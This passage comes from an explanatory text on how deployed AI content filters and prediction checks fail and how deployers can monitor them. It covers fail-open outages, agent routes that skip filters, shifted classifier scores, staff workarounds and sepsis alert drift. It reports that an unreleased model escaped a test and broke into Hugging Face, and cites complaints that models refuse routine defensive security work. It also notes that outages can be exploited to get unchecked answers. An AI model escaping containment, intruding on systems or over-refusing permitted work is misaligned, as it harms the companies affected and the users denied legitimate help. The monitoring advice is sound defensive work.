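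In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) describes attaching a content filter to a model and then using the model through an agent, a program that lets the model carry out tasks. Klymok tried to trigger every category of the filter, and the agent answered normally each time. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in direct tests, so the setup was probably correct, but that the agent route might not be enforcing it. Direct tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

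Some gaps in screening are documented. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that the built-in connection to Model Armor, Google's screening service, does not support prompts containing documents such as PDFs. The developer has to send those to Model Armor separately. A bank that relied only on the built-in connection would therefore screen customers' typed questions but not the letters they upload.

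The check's own log has no entry for a request that never arrived, so the deployer has to find these gaps by comparing the number of predictions the application used with the number of results the check recorded. If an application used 10,000 predictions in one day and the check recorded 9,400 results, 600 predictions bypassed the check.

### When a check cannot run

A check that runs as a separate service can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The program that called it must then either let the case through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed).

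Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI models fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code and reason for ending, and the only sign of the failure is an error message inside a field called "content_filter_results". In the page's examples, an answer that passed the filter has no moderation details, so a program has to infer that the filter ran from the absence of an error.

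That inference is fragile because Microsoft's guide to its wider range of hosted models gives the field's name without the final "s". A program that looks for the wrong spelling will miss the error and treat every unfiltered answer as clean.

Google's connection to Model Armor also fails open when the service is unreachable or has an internal error. But if the template that holds the customer's screening rules doesn't exist in the region handling the request, the request fails. A deployer who tested only the missing template would therefore wrongly expect requests to fail during an outage too.

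MuleSoft's gateway software sits between a company's programs and the models they use, and can send text to Amazon's guardrail service. If the call fails or gets no reply within five seconds, the gateway rejects the request by default. Customers can change the time limit or set the gateway to fail open, which lets the request through unchecked.

Neither default suits everyone. During an outage nothing separates the good predictions from the bad, so the deployer has to apply Chow's rule to all of them at once:

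**fail closed if cost of the fallback < error rate with no check × cost of an error**

The table compares the two choices for an outage of about an hour. For the lender, an error costs 20 units and a review costs 1, as in the threshold examples. For the chatbot, one exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

| Cases during the outage | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 loan applications, 8% predicted wrongly | 32 errors, cost 640 | 400 reviews, cost 400 |
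| 400 loan applications, 3% predicted wrongly | 12 errors, cost 240 | 400 reviews, cost 400 |
| 40,000 chatbot exchanges | 4 harmful requests go unchecked | 39,996 harmless requests refused |

The lender with the less accurate predictor should fail closed, and the other lender should fail open. The chatbot's operator should fail closed only if one harmful answer is about 10,000 times as bad as one refusal. That ratio is plausible for instructions on making a nerve agent but implausible for a rude joke, so an operator may reasonably fail closed on some subjects and open on others.

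The calculation doesn't account for reviews becoming more burdensome when reviewers can't keep up. It also leaves out that somebody who wants an unchecked answer may wait for an outage or try to cause one. This makes failing open more dangerous for restricted subjects than one would estimate from the average rate of harmful requests.

A program's intermediate options include retrying the check, holding non-urgent cases, and running a cruder check on its own machine, such as a keyword rule.

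### Languages nobody validated

A check can run on every request and still protect poorly on types of requests it was never tested on. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many other languages, but that quality may vary and customers should do their own testing.

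Using the same threshold for every language can contribute to missed detections. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmful English texts follow a bell curve with an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.70 catches 93% of them. If scores for harmful texts in a less familiar language average 0.65 with the same spread, that threshold catches only 31%. When that language makes up 5% of the harmful texts, the overall catch rate falls only from 93% to 90%, a drop that a deployer could easily overlook.

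Filters can also block harmless requests. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reports on behalf of LG Electronics that Microsoft's filter had blocked two requests in Korean, which is not among the eight languages. The first was a harmless question about whether there was any recent IT news, and the second was a request for news about Yemen. The filter had rated both as high-severity violence. Two requests are too few to establish that the language caused these ratings.

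The election test found a similar imbalance. The AI products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Some of those refusals may have come from the models themselves rather than from separate checks.

The deployer can find such differences by having fluent speakers translate the test cases, then comparing catch rates and false refusals by language. Until then, the written application scope should list only the validated languages, and requests in other languages should go to a fallback. The deployer could instead translate those requests into English first, but translation can lose the detail that made a request harmful, so the translator and the check need to be tested together.

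### Sepsis alerts in a pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after its clinical AI committee decided to stop using the model that produced them. The model was widely used and came from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising false alerts.

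Checking whether new inputs resembled the training data might not have helped, because a temperature of 39°C was the same input in April as in January, even though by April it often had a different cause.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They kept the threshold at a score of 6 and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily averages for individual weeks, numbered from the week of the first COVID-19 case.

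| Week | Patients | Alerts | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals having fewer patients after they cancelled planned operations. If none of the absent patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been 14.4% of the 6,634 patients who remained. That accounts for a little under half of the increase. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day.

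The evidence that those alerts were wrong is weaker than the letter by Finlayson and colleagues implies. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even correct alerts can be too many for nurses to answer, and hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis. Nurses' complaints led to the pause at Michigan three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived.

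Slow changes in a model's performance seldom prompt complaints. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model for intensive care, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on patients from 2017 to 2019. With the threshold fixed at a 10% risk, the model missed one more of every 11 patients with sepsis in the later period than in the earlier one, and raised seven more false alarms for every 89 patients without sepsis. Averaged over the years between, false alarms rose by less than one per hundred patients without sepsis each year, a change no nurse would notice from one month to the next.

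Finlayson and colleagues list many other causes. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, so that a detectable amount no longer means what it did. An update to the record software may redefine a variable. In both cases every field is complete and within its range, so the record passes the data-sufficiency and range checks. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that IT departments warn the people responsible for a model before changing anything that supplies data to it.

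### Updates that move the scores

The check itself can change too. A supplier may release a new classifier that ranks texts in the same order as the old one but scores each text 0.10 lower. Its AUROC is the same, so the supplier can honestly report no loss of quality. But in the earlier example, the average score of harmful English texts would fall from 0.85 to 0.75, and a threshold left at 0.70 would catch 69% of them instead of 93%.

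Lee's complaint about the Korean requests may be an example. LG had not changed its settings, but the filter now rated the two requests "low" severity instead of "high" and let them pass. Lee asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier, whether the change was deliberate, and whether customers could see a history of such changes. The published answer does not address these questions. It records only that Microsoft supplied filter settings that blocked the prompts and that the customer considered the matter resolved. An updated classifier is therefore only one possible cause. The lower rating looks like an improvement here, but LG could tell an improvement from a fault only by judging the requests itself.

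A resemblance check that uses an embedding model can fail without notice if an engineer updates the model but keeps the lists of numbers that the old model produced for earlier questions. The check then compares numbers from two different models, so the distances are meaningless, but it still returns a score for every case.

To guard against updates that shift a check's scores, the deployer can fix the check's version where the supplier allows it and keep a set of labelled cases with their scores. Before an update goes live, the deployer runs both versions on these cases. If every score has fallen by 0.10, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 restores the old behaviour. Usually the update also changes how the cases rank, so the deployer has to use the labelled data to choose a new threshold.

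### Workarounds by staff

Staff who meet too many false refusals find ways around the check, most simply by using the override button. In the first worked example of coverage, 140 of the 200 stopped predictions were correct, so an employee who overrides every stop is right 70% of the time and has little reason to read each one, but also releases the 60 errors. An override rate close to 100%, or overrides that take two seconds each, suggests that nobody is reading the cases.

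People can also get past a check by entering whatever it will accept. When a lender makes the field for existing debts compulsory, a clerk in a hurry can type 0. This is worse than the imputed averages discussed under data sufficiency, because the program can mark a value it filled in itself but can't tell a false zero from a real one. False zeros do show up in the totals. If 3% of applications used to lack a debt figure, and the share reporting no debts rises from 10% to 13% in the week the field becomes compulsory, most of the new zeros are probably false. Values that cluster just inside a limit are also suspicious, because people may have entered them to pass the check. Finlayson and colleagues give a related example from hospitals, where higher payments for sepsis led to a measurable rise in recorded diagnoses.

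Staff may also move to a tool with no checks. Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that security teams have reason to do so. Bianco complains that models refuse routine defensive tasks, such as unpacking malicious code or explaining a working attack. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, whose guardrails OpenAI had removed for a test, escaped from the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions. Bianco says the switch delayed the response.

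Bianco accepts that the guardrails make sense for the general public. Verified access, such as Anthropic's programmes for Mythos 5.2, could spare investigators some refusals, but only if their team applied before the emergency. Bianco describes one incident and gives no refusal rates, so it is hard to say how large the problem is. Bianco advises organisations to start recording refusal rates.

Hugging Face switched openly, but an employee who pastes malicious code into a private account leaves no record with the employer. The refusal rate on the official system may then fall, which can look like progress but is good news only if the number of requests has held steady. Suppose a team sends 300 security questions a day and the check refuses 45 of them, or 15%. If the team takes the 150 most sensitive questions elsewhere, the check may refuse only 3 of the remaining 150, or 2%.

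### Recording that a check ran

Most of these failures are easy to miss because programs tend to record a check only when it flags a problem. A missing record can therefore mean that the check found nothing, failed or never ran. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, written for users of the company's testing software, points out that a normal answer with no block signal does not prove that Google's screening ran. It advises tracking skipped and failed screening separately from clean results.

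When Model Armor blocks a model's response instead of the user's prompt, Promptfoo's software treats the block as a general provider error. A tester who counted only guardrail results would wrongly conclude that the check had missed the response.

A useful log has separate entries for checks that passed, fired, timed out, returned an error or were skipped. It also records the score, the threshold, the versions of the check and the predictor, and the route by which the case arrived. If scores are stored, a shift of 0.10 is visible in their average on the first day, even if few cases cross the threshold.

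Suppliers provide some measurements. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* describes ready-made ones that a customer can display in a few minutes. They start only when the application calls the guardrail, so the number of outputs used has to come from the application's own records.

### Known cases and random audits

The most direct test of a live check is to send it a case it must block. A program can do this every ten minutes through every route to the model, along with a case that must pass, because a check that blocks everything would otherwise appear to work. Labeling the test cases keeps people from acting on the results.

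A check that is completely down fails the first such test. Partial failures take longer. If a check skips a share q of requests at random, the chance that k tests include at least one skipped request is:

**1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

If each test has a 5% chance (q) of exposing a failure, it takes 59 tests to reach a 95% chance of detecting it, or just under ten hours at one test every ten minutes. The tests should include cases that score close to the threshold, because an obviously forbidden request may still trigger the check after an update that lets borderline ones through.

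Known cases are fixed, so testing on them can't reveal a change in the world. Detecting one requires taking a random sample of the cases that the control layer let through and finding out whether the predictions were right. The sample should come from the application's list of the outputs it used, because the check's log omits everything that bypassed the check.

If 300 audited cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. An audit of 400 cases a month would usually reveal a rise in the error rate from 2.5% to 5%, because the expected number of errors would rise from 10 to 20, and chance alone seldom adds that many. But if a harm occurs in only one in 10,000 cases, about 97% of random samples of 300 would contain none. The operator then has to add cases with scores just below the threshold, and count them separately so that they don't distort the estimate for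 ordinary traffic.

The correct answer may also arrive late. A lender waits months to learn whether a borrower repays, so it has to rely on a loan officer's opinion until then.

### Watching the firing rate

The number of times a check fires is available at once and needs no labels. If a check normally fires on 2% of 10,000 daily cases, the expected number is 200. When cases are independent, the standard deviation is:

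**√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14**

Three standard deviations on each side give a band of 158 to 242. A count outside it should send someone to look.

A drop in how often a check fires matters as much as a rise, but it is harder to notice. If a check that normally fires 200 times a day fires 300 times, customers and reviewers complain, so people would probably notice even without monitoring. At 120 times a day, the only visible effect is faster service, though 40% of requests may be skipping the check, an update may have lowered the scores, or staff may have learned what to type to avoid triggering it.

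The daily band misses smaller losses. If 15% of requests bypass the check, the expected daily count falls to 170, which is still inside the band. A weekly total is more sensitive. The same bypass would reduce it to about 1,190, which is below the band of 1,289 to 1,511 for 70,000 cases.

Chance alone will push a daily count outside the band about once a year, so a deployer who watches twenty separate counts, one for each language and route, should expect about twenty false alarms a year. Small groups need to be counted over longer periods. A language with 100 requests a day should produce two firings a day on average, but would produce none on 13% of days even if the check worked. Thirty days with no firings, when 60 were expected, is very unlikely to be chance. Real cases also arrive in patterns, so comparing a Sunday with earlier Sundays is better than comparing it with the formula.

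The share of patients with an alert is a better guide than the number of alerts, as the hospital figures show. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients had an alert on an average day. One week after that case, the share was 10.6%, above a three-standard-deviation limit of about 10.0%. The number of alerts had barely changed, because there were fewer patients. A monitor on the share would have flagged the change about two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts, although a single hospital would have a wider limit because it has fewer patients than the 24 hospitals combined.

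A check can begin to fail while still stopping the same number of cases. If a check stops 200 cases a day, and an update makes it miss 50 of them while a new application form makes it stop 50 good ones, the total is still 200. Only labelled cases can reveal the failure, either from the audit or from people who notice that something is wrong. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report a doubtful prediction, and to tell those clinicians what happened as a result. Wong and colleagues add that a hospital must be able to assess and disable its alerts quickly, which means deciding beforehand who may switch them off.
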